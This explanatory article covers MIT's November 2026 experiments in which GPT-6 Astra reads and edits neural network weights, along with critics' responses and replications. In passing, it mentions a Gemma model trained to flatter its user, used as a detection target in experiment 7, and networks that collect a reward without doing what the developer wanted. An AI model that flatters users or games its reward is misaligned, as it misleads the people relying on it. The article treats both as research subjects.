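# GPT-6 Astra's direct edits to neural network weights: the MIT experiments of November 2026

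## What network weights are and what the MIT group published

Weight-space programming is a proposed way of building and repairing neural networks. A large language model reads another network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how that network turns inputs into outputs, and rewrites them by reasoning, without a training run. The name comes from Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, four researchers at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), who published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November 2026. In their best-known result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, and that model's score on a test of competition mathematics rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Within a day critics were arguing that Astra had done ordinary engineering work.

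The four authors published a research blog post on Takehi's own website. Many readers called it a paper, but no formal preprint seems to have followed in November. A team at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated several of the experiments that month in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), which still cited the blog post. The post has not been peer reviewed, but outsiders can check much of it because the authors released their logs.

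### Weights and layers

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The input arrives as a list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last list is the output. In the simplest kind of layer, every new number is a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant, and a fixed function then bends the result. In symbols:

y = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the incoming list, W is a table of weights with one row for each number in the new list, b holds the constants (usually counted among the weights), and f is the bending function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without f, a single layer could do the same computation as a stack of layers. A block of such layers is called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each position in a layer's output list is called a unit, or neuron.

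One of the MIT group's networks plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout and has 17,253 weights. The programmer Sean Goedecke unpacked its first layer in a few lines of code in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026). The board has 10 × 10 squares, and each square has five input channels that mark such things as the player's piece, moving objects and obstacles. The resulting 500 inputs feed 32 units, which takes 16,000 weights and 32 constants. The remaining 1,221 numbers match a second layer of 32 units (1,056) and an output layer with a score for each of five moves (165). More than nine-tenths of the numbers are therefore in the first layer, where each weight applies to one kind of object on one square of the board.

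Running a network means doing this calculation with the weights held fixed. Engineers call one run a forward pass. The MIT group used the term more loosely in its experiment budgets, where one forward pass is one permitted request to run the network on a batch of texts or problems, and a batch may hold hundreds.

A network's weights and architecture together fully specify what it will do with any input. David Atkinson's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024) makes this the starting point for research on reading weights. Whatever a network has learned is therefore in the weights file, but recognising it there is hard.

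### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through its layers. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has two parts: attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP then transforms each token's vector separately.

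Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Whatever an MLP adds in layer 10 is still present in layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. Changing a few weights in one MLP can therefore affect every later layer and, through those layers, the choice of every following token.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds. If the model begins to repeat itself, the repeated text becomes part of its input, and it may keep repeating until it reaches the token limit, the longest answer the tester allows.

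### How training sets the numbers

Nobody chooses these weights one by one. Training usually starts from random values and measures the error of the network's outputs as a single number, the loss L. For each weight w, a procedure called backpropagation then works out the slope ∂L/∂w, that is, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

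w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The step size η is small, and the procedure repeats this update many thousands of times on fresh batches of examples. Adam and Muon, the two optimisers that Takehi and colleagues name, are refinements of this rule that adjust the steps. Both calculate their steps from the slopes, without any information about what the network is for.

No answer sheet gives the right move for each position in a game, so a network can learn by reinforcement learning instead. It plays, collects rewards, and learns from the results. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It estimates how much better or worse each move turned out than expected and makes the better moves more probable. It also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, so that one lucky game cannot ruin the network's play. The updates are still made by gradient descent.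 In the MIT experiments, PPO was used to train the game-playing and car-driving networks that Astra had to read or repair, and to produce opponents and benchmarks for the networks that Astra wrote.

### Why people consider trained weights unreadable

Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Nothing in that process requires each unit to have one job, or the weights for one job to be stored together. The order of the units in a hidden layer is also arbitrary, because the network computes exactly the same thing if the units are shuffled and their weights are moved to match. The size of the weights gives a programmer little help in deciding where to start reading. Goworek and colleagues describe a PPO-trained Breakout network in which nearly every weight is in use, with a typical magnitude of 0.08 and none as large as 9.

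Printed at 500 numbers to the page, the small Breakout network would fill 35 pages, and Qwen3.5-0.8B would fill about 1.6 million.

Researchers have mostly accepted this. *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields* (Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2025) describes the traditional view of weights as "opaque byproducts of optimization" that are hard to interpret or manipulate. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) also starts from the observation that researchers usually treat weights as the end product of training and focus on data, features and architectures.

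The habit has exceptions. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study what the components of trained networks do, and they have identified some, such as components that copy earlier text. Others have made weights without training them in the usual way. Takehi and colleagues, in an opening passage translated on a Korean developers' forum as *LLM은 신경망 가중치를 읽고 쓸 수 있을까요?* (2026), list the current ways of obtaining weights: optimisation, networks specially trained to write weights, and compilers that convert formal programs. Tracr (2023) is a compiler of this kind that turns programs in a small purpose-built language into the weights of a transformer. Before Astra, *NeuroGen* (2025) had already proposed using language models to generate a network's parameters from a description of the data, the task and the architecture, but only after a first stage of training on saved copies of other networks.

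The MIT authors' method drops that special preparation. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the follow-up paper, restates their definition, in which a general-purpose language model reads and writes the weights directly, working from a specification in ordinary language and using no optimiser or gradient descent. Here, the editor is the model that proposes the changes, and the target is the network whose weights it reads or changes.

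### The editor, the main target and the tests

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two months before the post. The MIT Media Lab's *In 1979, Researchers Here Said "Put That There"* describes it as OpenAI's most powerful model up to then, one that could operate a computer desktop, write code, browse the web and carry out long tasks. Reviewers at the newsletter Latent Space, who had early access and ran more than 20 billion tokens through it, described it as a fully capable AI engineer that helps to choose and train models, label data and read logs. Its machine-learning ability is relevant to the arguments about the MIT results because a model with knowledge of the interpretability literature can apply published methods to a new network.

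Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small model, with about 800 million weights. Alibaba lets anyone download them, which makes it possible for outsiders to edit them. The model has a thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), this mode is off by default. The MIT group tested the model with thinking on and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer.

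The MIT group scored the model on three public tests. MATH-500 has 500 problems from mathematics competitions. GSM8K has grade-school word problems that each take a few steps of arithmetic. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. The group asked Astra only for better mathematics, so they used IFEval to check whether the edits would also help or harm the model elsewhere.

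### The eight experiments

The post covers reading, repairing and writing, on targets ranging from 17,000 to 800 million weights. Its abstract does not distinguish clearly between these, so a reader could easily think that Astra did everything by looking at rows of numbers. Matthew Honnibal, who created the language-processing library spaCy, objected to this in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (2026) and set out the conditions for each experiment. The table follows his breakdown.

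| No. | Task for Astra | Target | Weights | Saw the raw numbers? | Had Python? | Could run the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the game | Four game-playing MLPs | 17,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Name the shape it draws | Three image-generating MLPs | 24,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Name the training language; find the parts that copy text | Three small transformers | 7.2 million | No | Yes | No |
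| 4 | Repair a driver that gets stuck | Car-driving network | 172,000 | Yes | No | No, but had one recorded failure |
| 5 | Write game players from nothing | Three game-playing MLPs | 20,000 | Nothing to read: all started at zero | No | No |
| 6 | Write a Go player | Network for a 9 × 9 board | 1.5 million | No | Yes | 0 to 50 forward passes |
| 7a | Pick the sycophantic model of two | Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | No | Yes | No |
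| 7b | The same | Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | No | Yes | Up to 16 texts, attention patterns only |
| 8 | Improve its mathematics | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 800 million | No | Yes | Up to 50 forward passes |
| 8b | The same | Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | No | Yes | Up to 50 forward passes |

In experiments 1, 2 and 4, the prompt gave the weights as text, many thousands of decimal numbers, and Astra had to answer in a single reply. The prompt for the first experiment tells the model to "work from the weights" and rules out using code or a calculator, or running anything else. The four games were Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. All four networks had the same architecture, inputs and set of moves, so only the weights could reveal which game a network played. Experiment 2 used small diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Each had learned to draw either a circle, a triangle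 or a square.

When Astra had Python, it wrote short programs that loaded the weights, multiplied matrices or measured their size, and then it read the printed results. It never saw Qwen's 800 million weights directly. In experiment 3, the group first removed the input and output layers of the small transformers so that Astra had to work from the middle of the network. In experiment 7, Astra had to distinguish a model that habitually flattered its user from an otherwise similar one. When it failed using the weights alone, the group made the task easier by letting it see attention patterns for texts of its own choosing. These patterns show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one.

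In experiment 4, Astra had to repair a network trained with PPO to drive a simulated car. The car must back up before it can jump an obstacle, and the network had never learned to do this. Astra received the weights, a description of the scene and a recording of one failed attempt. In experiment 5, Astra had to produce complete players for the MinAtar versions of Breakout, Asterix and Seaquest. MinAtar is a set of simplified Atari games for testing learning algorithms. Astra had the rules of each game but could not try any moves.

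In the two largest writing tasks, Go and Qwen, Astra could also test its changes by running the target, within a fixed budget of forward passes. For Qwen, it had practice problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH as well. Astra could not write a training loop in any of the tasks. Otherwise, it could have used Python to train the target by gradient descent, and the experiments would have measured nothing new.

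Most conditions had a single run. Andreas Maier, whose newsletter article *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) sorts the experiments by the strength of their evidence, points out that there was one generated network for each MinAtar game and each Go budget, and one attempt for each Qwen budget. The group then scored many of these networks over a thousand games or more, which shows precisely how good a particular network is but not how much luck went into producing it.

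### What the authors released

Maier singles out the release as something the authors did very well, and it is unusually complete. The public repository holds every prompt and reply, each piece of code that Astra ran and its output, the networks Astra read or wrote, and the evaluation behind each reported number. An audit of all 1,125 messages from Astra confirmed that it never had tools beyond those the experiment allowed. The edited Qwen is also public, as an exact list of differences from the original. An engineer at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, rebuilt the edited model from the logs and reran the evaluation.

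Other people began using the files immediately. The developer Simon Willison, in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026), confirmed that the four game prompts are identical apart from the weights, then sent them to other models with one-line commands. The Pac-Man prompt took 46 minutes on his laptop. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* lets visitors run the original and the edited Qwen side by side in a browser.

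The logs contain summaries of Astra's reasoning but not the reasoning itself, which is hidden from users. Others can measure the scores again, but any account of why Astra chose a particular edit depends on those summaries and on Astra's own notes. The release also lacks the PPO-trained networks used for comparison on the MinAtar games, so when Goworek and colleagues set out to replicate that part, they had to take the comparison scores from the post.

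### The reception

*GPT-6徒手“修”好千问小模型，AI开始动别人的脑子了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the announcement on X had passed 5.5 million views within 14 hours and that a screenshot of the Qwen result was all over the Chinese internet on 3 November. It attributed the interest to two questions: whether improving a model still requires large-scale training, and who has the right to alter somebody else's model. The second question was more sensitive in China, where Qwen is popular with developers, because a closed American model had made the changes.

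On the day of publication, the US technology site VentureBeat ran Franzen's *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (2026), which collected the first reactions from X. Some engineers welcomed a possible new way to maintain models without retraining them. Maxime Fournes, head of Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, warned that successful weight editing could speed up dangerous progress. By the next morning, the French site Numerama was presenting the story as a dispute in Baba Aissa's *« Étrangement doués »* (2026), whose headline came from the authors' own description of language models as strangely gifted at this work. Honnibal and Goedecke published their objections the same day. The Turing Institute team then spent three days on its replication to separate the "(understandable) online hype" from what was new.

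## The case for a new way of making neural networks

Takehi and colleagues at MIT argue that throughout the history of deep learning, researchers have put "simplistic inductive biases" into small symbolic rules, such as the optimisers Adam and Muon. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a method before it is applied to any data. Takehi and colleagues predict that weights "will soon be *natively* optimized" instead by language models that reason about them deliberately.

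### What Adam and Muon assume

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the slope and v for the square of the slope. Leaving out some small corrections, its update is:

w ← w − η · m / √v

Because of the division by √v, a weight whose slope is always tiny moves about as far per step as one whose slope is always large. Adam's assumption is that each weight can be handled as a separate number. Muon works on a whole table of weights at once. It averages the slopes for that table into a matrix M and factors M into UΣVᵀ. Here U and V hold a set of independent directions, and Σ records how hard the slopes push along each one. Muon then drops Σ:

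W ← W − η · UVᵀ

Every direction gets a step of the same size. This works well in practice, but the arithmetic is the same whether a table of weights helps to find the ball in Breakout or to choose the next word of a proof. The network's purpose affects the updates only through the loss or the reward.

Takehi and colleagues describe Astra as reasoning about what each part of a network does or should do, and editing the weights accordingly. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights without a plan for any part of the network.

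The car-driving network is the best example. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026), PPO had trained it for about a billion steps, and the car still got stuck in all 256 test drives. Reinforcement learning can make a move more likely only after the network has tried it and been rewarded. If the car never backs up far enough to clear the obstacle, the network can't learn from its rewards that it should. Anyone who knows that a jump needs a run-up can work out from a description of the scene that the car should back up first, and Astra wrote that manoeuvre into the weights.

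Jayden Teoh, one of the four authors, had helped to build a partial version of the idea twelve days earlier. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) kept gradient descent, which weight-space programming does without, but let a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the optimiser's code during training. Claude monitors the run and can give each group of weights its own rule. On a small language model for Amharic, the standard recipe finished at 83.48 bits per sentence on unseen text (lower is better), and the same recipe with Claude adjusting the optimiser finished at 81.11. An ordinary search over a single number, the step size, found a fixed setting that did slightly better, at 80.89, but a search takes several full training runs and Claude needed only one. Starting from that setting, Claude reached 80.73. Bai and colleagues expect the method to help most with new architectures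 and datasets, for which nobody has a good recipe yet.

### Weights as readable code

Takehi said on X, as Franzen reported, that models may come to treat raw weights "like readable, editable code", diagnosing failures and patching them directly. A programmer fixes a bug by reproducing it, finding the lines responsible, changing them and testing the result. In fine-tuning, the usual way to change a finished model, an engineer collects examples of good behaviour and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the outputs resemble them, without anyone finding the source of the fault.

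The authors use "natively" to mean that the language model itself decides on the change to a network. This excludes training loops, because a program that computes slopes and follows them would leave that decision to an optimiser. It allows other code, such as the Python programs that Astra wrote for the larger networks. Critics dispute whether "native" is a fair word for the methods that are allowed.

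The analogy fits best where Astra wrote a network from scratch. According to Maier, Astra made the Breakout player by first designing a procedure (work out where the ball will land, then move the paddle there) and then translating it into weights. Those weights are readable because they began as a program. 凤凰网 suggested this could make it possible to compile rules and strategies from ordinary language straight into a network.

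Trained networks are harder to understand than ordinary software. A function in a software project usually has a name, a place in a file and perhaps a comment from its author, but Franzen points out that individual weights need not have such a clear meaning. Reading them is more like working out what a program does from its machine code, which people can do, though slowly and with good tools.

### What would follow if the authors are right

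The most immediate change would be in how developers ask for repairs. Franzen imagines an AI debugger that would take a developer's plain-language description of a failure, investigate the network, identify a cause and propose a patch. No such product exists yet. Today the developer has to specify the repair through examples or a reward. The network may learn an accidental feature that the examples share, or find a way to collect the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

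An edit made for a reason also gives others a claim to test. Gradient descent makes many millions of small adjustments to a model without an explanation for them. Astra explained its edit to Qwen with a diagnosis that the model was stuck in thinking loops, which the group could check by counting how many answers still ran into the token limit. 凤凰网 expects this to matter for audits, since a regulator or a customer could ask where in a model some behaviour comes from. But the explanation is only as reliable as the test used to check it. Astra's account of its own reasoning is a self-report, which Maier considers weaker evidence.

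Training data might matter less, too. Astra had only the rules of each MinAtar game and no recorded moves. The blogger Lex Toumbourou tried a task that has no such rules, recognising handwritten digits. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to set all 5,994 weights of a small network for this task. Claude never saw the images and could not fit anything to them. It had 50 attempts, and after each one it received the loss, the accuracy and a table of which digits the network had mistaken for which. Three runs ended with 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% of the test digits correct, close to what the Adam optimiser reaches after 50 steps.

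Fifty steps is a very short training run, so this is a modest target. The method also still used data. About half the attempts in each run were measurements, and Claude then built its classifier from the results.

Toumbourou noticed that Claude had worked like a computer-vision engineer of the 1990s, starting with line detectors and hand-drawn templates of each digit. One reason the field gave up that approach was the labour of designing good features. In the 1998 paper that introduced this set of digits, Yann LeCun and his co-authors called it "a daunting task" that engineers had to repeat for every new problem. A defender of the MIT view can reasonably reply that the repetition was daunting because people had to do it, and that a language model can start again on each new problem with some computing time. That answers the complaint about labour, but it leaves open whether designed features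 can ever be as good as learned ones, and a score of 91% on handwritten digits is not evidence that they can.

Alex Zhang, another of the four authors, has made the more ambitious suggestion that a language model could fill in the weights of a new architecture from those of existing models. A new design usually starts from random numbers and must be fully trained before anyone can tell whether it is any good. Bai and colleagues also write that when a new architecture trains badly with Adam or Muon, the design may be poor, or it may just need a different optimiser. A network that started with competent weights would be easier to judge.

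The nearest attempt so far came later in November. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Neon design a program that counts patterns in 31.8 billion tokens of text, such as which tokens tend to follow which, and stores the counts in large tables. Kim then used gradient descent to train a network of 103 million weights that reads from the tables. The tables, which gradient descent did not change, make up 97% of the finished model's stored bytes. The combined model reached a perplexity of 46.4 on unseen documents, against 52.1 for the same network without tables (lower perplexity means better prediction).

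This is less like Zhang's proposal than the 97% figure suggests. The tables hold nearly 8 gigabytes of statistics that the comparison model did not have. The part that learns to use the tables still needed ordinary training, and the numbers in them came from text instead of from another model.

Slashdot's *MIT Researchers Used GPT-6 Astra To Edit Qwen's Open Weights Directly* (2026) reproduces enthusiastic first-day posts on X from two researchers outside MIT. Chandan Singh, a researcher at Voyage AI, thought the authors were "*underselling* the approach". Yuchen Jin of the software company Databricks compared the work to gene editing and called it "even cooler than distillation", the technique of training a small model on a larger one's outputs. He also imagined a large model editing a smaller one to "dramatically improve its capabilities". That goes further than the authors do, since they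 do not say that the edit taught Qwen things it could not do before, as distillation can.

### Systems trained to produce weights

The idea of producing a network's weights without running gradient descent on that network predates the MIT post. Northeastern University (2026) lists existing approaches, including hypernetworks (networks that output another network's weights), autoencoders that learn a compressed description of weights, and diffusion models that generate weights much as image models generate pictures. All of them need training before they can produce useful weights, and several existing methods generate only part of the target network's weights.

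The most ambitious statement of this programme is a May 2026 position paper, *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026). It proposes treating the millions of existing trained networks as a kind of data, like text or images. Very few of the possible settings of a network's weights work well, and the paper argues that the good ones lie close together in small, highly structured regions. A generator that has learned the shape of those regions can produce new weights on demand. The paper reports that such weights often match fine-tuning with orders of magnitude less computation. The successes so far are mostly with adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a fixed model, and the paper acknowledges that generating a whole frontier model is still out of reach.

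*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, July 2026) already delivers something close to the plain-language programming that the MIT researchers hope for. It handles small jobs that are hard to write as exact rules, such as spotting the important lines in a log file or repairing badly formatted data. The user describes the job in words, and a compiler model with 4 billion weights turns the description into an adapter for a fixed Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. The smaller model then does the job on a laptop. It performs as well as a 32-billion-weight model prompted with the same request and uses about one-fiftieth of the memory.

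That compiler was trained on 10 million examples, and it writes adapters for one model. The MIT group did not train Astra to write weights. The same general-purpose model worked on game players, a Go network and two language models of different designs, with a new description each time. For reading weights, the approach Atkinson described in 2024 was to train a second network to predict some property of the first, and most such work had aimed at properties like test accuracy or training settings. Astra answered in words, and the MIT group could change the question without building a new system.

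This generality is the strongest reason to call weight-space programming something new. The drawback is that Astra has to investigate every target from scratch, whereas a trained generator does most of its computation once, during training, and then needs little to produce each set of weights. Astra had also learned a great deal about neural networks from its own training, so "untrained" means only that nobody prepared it for this particular task.

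### What the authors concede

The announcement on X used the phrase "early signs", and the post itself sets a limit on the Qwen result. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) restates this limit: editing can clear away whatever keeps a model from using a skill it already has, but it can't supply a missing skill. The group's control experiment also supports this. Astra's edits raised the MATH-500 score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets into loops, by less than one point.

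This differs from the game experiments, in which Astra started from zeros and produced networks that could play, probably because the tasks are different. A good way to play Breakout can be described in a sentence or two, and Astra can translate that description into weights. But nobody can write down the procedure by which a language model solves competition problems. Gradient descent has been so useful because it doesn't require such a procedure, only a way to score the answers. For the authors' prediction to hold for large models, language models would have to discover these procedures inside trained networks or invent them. The November experiments contain no example of either.

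Adding plain facts can also be awkward. Kim found that writing new facts into the model's tables failed because the last few tokens before an answer nearly always come from the same question template. The facts went into a separate store instead.

The MIT group also has not shown that editing is cheaper than training. According to Franzen, Astra's most successful attempt on Qwen took 158 turns of conversation, 80 runs of Python and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting out a service failure. 凤凰网 says the method saves the gradient training, but the costs of diagnosis and testing remain. It still considers the method worthwhile for small companies, which could pay for calls to a model instead of maintaining training equipment. That depends on how much fine-tuning the same 800-million-weight model would have cost and how well it would have worked, and the MIT group did not run that comparison.

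## The case that it is ordinary engineering by a capable agent

The sceptics accepted the scores but objected to how Takehi and colleagues described them, especially the statement that language models read and write weights "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". They argued that Astra did what a good machine-learning engineer does, using the same tools and known methods. If so, the experiments would be evidence of how capable Astra is, but little evidence of a new way of making networks.

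### Two techniques in one post

Honnibal compares the post to a stage magician's act. A magician may repeat a trick using a different method each time, first rigging a prop, then palming the object, then steering a spectator's choice. The audience assumes there is a single method, so each performance seems to rule out their explanation of the previous one.

He thinks the post's abstract has the same effect. It first says that Astra can tell a network's purpose "just by looking at the raw weights", then introduces Qwen with the word "Likewise". Many readers will conclude that Astra looked at Qwen's raw weights too. But Astra had Python in every experiment on a language model. It worked from raw numbers without tools only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights, and Qwen has more than 4,000 times as many weights as the largest of these.

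It matters whether there was one technique or two. If a single technique could do both jobs, its success on the small networks would show that it works without running anything, and its success on Qwen would show that it doesn't depend on a tiny network with a simple layout. Each result would rule out the easy explanation for the other. Honnibal writes that such a technique "would imply a deep capability", because it would require a grasp of the network as a whole.

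Two simple techniques could explain Astra's successes with the games and with Qwen. Astra may have recognised the games because the first layer of each network follows the layout of the board. It may have repaired Qwen by trying one change after another and keeping what worked. Neither success shows that a model can understand a large trained network from its weights. The MIT group came closest to testing that with the sycophantic Gemma model, when Astra could analyse the weights in Python but could not run the model. Maier reports that Astra failed in all four attempts.

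Honnibal overstates one point when he writes that the game-playing experiments also relied on Python programs. In his own table, this is true only of Go. Astra wrote the MinAtar players and repaired the car's network without tools. The car is the hardest case for his argument, because Astra read the raw numbers of a trained network and changed them successfully. Still, this was one edit to one small network, and Astra had a recording of the failure to work from.

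A defender of the post could also reply that it never claims Astra uses a single technique. Its definition requires only that Astra reason its way to a change without a training loop, and allows any other tools. An engineer who reads a short program by eye and uses a debugger on a long one is still doing one job. This seems right as a defence of the name, but it makes Astra a versatile engineer, which is how the sceptics describe it.

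Willison also wanted the two topics kept apart, and found the experiments without tools more interesting. Jay (2026), in *MIT神作被锤爆*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, blamed the presentation. Jay compared Astra in the Qwen experiment to a coach on the sidelines, who programs, runs and observes but does not read the player's mind.

### What a competent researcher could do

Goedecke goes further than Honnibal and argues that "a smart human ML researcher" could have done everything in the post. He thinks a few lines of Python are enough to make the game networks recognisable. To repair Qwen, he says he would have tried writing some texts that loop and some that don't, comparing the model's internal vectors on the two sets, finding the weights that contribute most to the difference, and trimming them. Heretic, a public tool for removing unwanted behaviour from language models,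 already works roughly this way.

Astra took much the same route, starting from four pairs of short texts. Two weeks later, Wang, Hsu and colleagues at UC San Diego reached a similar conclusion in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (2026). They write that Astra "is acting like a clever researcher" who applies existing methods of activation steering. They also point out that the MIT group's prompt named looping as a possible problem, though it gave no remedy. Astra therefore had less to diagnose than the MIT paper's abstract suggests.

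Qwen got stuck in loops before it reached the testers' limit of 32,000 tokens, and Astra's edit let more answers finish within that limit. Goedecke mistakenly writes that the looping began after 32,000 tokens and that Qwen therefore failed on problems that needed longer answers. This error barely affects his argument, because the repair he proposes would be the same.

He mentions the networks that Astra wrote from scratch only in a footnote, although he calls them the most impressive example he is skipping. He argues that anyone who can express a task as a simple program can also express it as a network, and that people have built such networks by hand. Toumbourou found support for this in Astra's Go network, which resembles the hand-crafted systems that engineers built before deep learning. Maier adds that in the reading experiments, Astra used a method already published by the interpretability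 researchers Elhage and colleagues to find the parts of small transformers that copy text.

For the experiments without tools, the comparison works only if the human has a computer, because nobody can work through 16,000 weights in their head. Goedecke accepts this and calls Astra's feat "superhuman mental mathematics, not superhuman AI research". The distinction is fair, because a researcher has no reason to work without a computer.

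Hindsight is a bigger difficulty, because Goedecke described his repair after reading about Astra's. None of the eight experiments included a human. To settle the matter, someone would have to give a good engineer the unedited Qwen, the same prompt and the same 50 forward passes. Until then, both "well past what we'd expect from humans" and the claim that a competent person would have found the same patch remain untested. The sceptics have the stronger case, since they can point to published methods for most of the steps. Astra's use of short invented texts was less routine, though, and Wang and colleagues found that these gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's own answers did.

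### Weights as compiled code

The MIT researchers hope that models will treat weights like editable source code. Goedecke thinks weights are more like a compiler's output. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a processor runs. A skilled person or a language model can edit the binary directly. He calls this an impressive trick, but a programmer who wants different behaviour is still better off changing the source and recompiling.

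For a neural network, the source would be the training data, the rewards and the training code, and the compiler would be the training run. He concludes that the best way to change a model's weights is to train it normally, and that language models will speed up AI research "by improving *training*".

There is a good practical reason to agree with Goedecke. Astra's edit applies to particular weights in two layers of one release of Qwen. A new training run would produce different weights, so the edit would be lost, just as a patch to a binary is lost when somebody builds the next version. A better training recipe would help every later model. Teoh of the MIT group helped to build an earlier project in which Claude rewrote an optimiser's code during training, and that project fits Goedecke's forecast better than the MIT group's own.

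The analogy is weaker in other respects. Training a large model is much slower and more expensive than compiling a program usually is. Source code also specifies what the program should do, whereas no line in the training data instructs the model to loop. An engineer who wants to remove that fault at its source has to guess what to change, then train the model again to see whether the change worked.

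People also patch binaries mainly when they don't have the source. Developers who download an open-weight model are often in a similar position, because they don't get the original training data. They can still fine-tune the model on their own examples, so they need to know whether editing beats fine-tuning on cost and results, which the MIT group did not test. Goedecke's argument is therefore stronger for the laboratories that train models than for people who have to repair a finished one.

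### How much evidence each experiment provides

Maier instead sorts the results by how well they are supported. The upper group contains experiments whose outcomes the authors measured over many trials and outsiders can check from the released files. The lower group contains results that rest on a handful of correct answers, often to toy problems the authors designed themselves, along with Astra's explanations of its own reasoning.

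| Experiment | Maier's group | Evidence | Missing comparison or other weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving Qwen's mathematics | Upper | Three public tests and a count of answers that reached the token limit | No comparison with cheaper ways to stop loops, such as other sampling settings or removing a direction with existing tools |
| Repairing the car's driver | Upper | 1,024 test drives | Only one task and one edit |
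| Writing MinAtar players | Upper | 1,000 games for each network | No comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code |
| Writing a Go player | Upper | 2,000 games against each of two small PPO networks | The same, and no established Go program among the opponents |
| Naming games and shapes | Lower | Four and three correct answers | Labelled inputs and picture-like output weights give much away |
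| Naming a transformer's training language | Lower | Six correct answers in six attempts | Astra's stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62 |
| Picking the sycophantic model | Lower | Three correct choices between two models | Guessing would succeed one time in eight |

The comparison with ordinary code matters because Astra's players are strategies translated into weights. If the same strategy plays just as well when written as a short program, the scores measure how good the strategy is, and translating it into weights is a separate achievement. Maier calls the translation "a genuine capability", but does not accept it as evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training.

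He puts the Qwen repair, which Honnibal and Goedecke consider ordinary engineering, in a higher group than the reading of raw numbers, which Willison finds more interesting.

Some of the small samples are stronger evidence than others. Astra could easily have chosen correctly between two models three times by guessing. Guessing is unlikely to explain its four correct answers about the games, because the question "Which game was it trained on?" has far more than two possible answers. Those four answers still don't establish how often Astra would succeed on other networks. A model that could identify the game for only half of them would still get four out of four one time in sixteen.

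The upper group has a similar problem, because Astra made only one attempt under each condition. The Qwen results suggest that luck played a large part. On MATH-500, Astra's edit reached only 14.1% with 25 forward passes, against 48.1% with 50. On instruction following, the edit made with 25 passes scored 39.9%, below the 49.0% Astra had managed with ten, although a larger budget should not make the result worse.

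Barry soon supplied one of the missing comparisons by making a similar edit without using a language model. The method used a simple repetition detector and a linear program, a standard way to choose numbers under constraints, though Barry took the choice of layers from Astra. Barry's edit scored 47.8% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

### Whether it matters that a person could do it

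"A human could do it" is a good objection to the authors' claim about going past humans, but a poor reason to dismiss the work. Astra's best attempt on Qwen took less than a day, and Barry, who went through the logs, found that the edit was final after about ten hours. Astra needed 15 minutes to find the direction associated with looping and about eight hours to choose which weights to change and by how much. The last 17 forward passes only retested the finished edit.

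Astra spent those eight hours on trial and error. Barry's linear program does the same part of the job in a couple of runs of about a minute each, so an engineer who recognised the type of problem could have been much faster. But Barry could look at Astra's solution, and an unattended agent's slow work takes little of anyone's time. Few engineers know the steering literature, while a company can run many copies of Astra on many models.

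Goedecke says that people are excited because a superhuman ability to improve language models could cause recursive self-improvement. But AI systems that only matched a competent researcher could also speed up research, if they cost much less and did work that was holding it up. Goedecke's argument about compiled code is therefore his better one. If laboratories make progress mainly by improving training, cheap edits to finished weights will not speed them up much, whoever makes them.

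The sceptics are more impressed than their headlines suggest. Honnibal writes that working out how to make such edits productively "is not nothing", and that models only a year or two older could not have done any of this work. Jay describes this as an admission of enormous progress, which overstates what Honnibal wrote.

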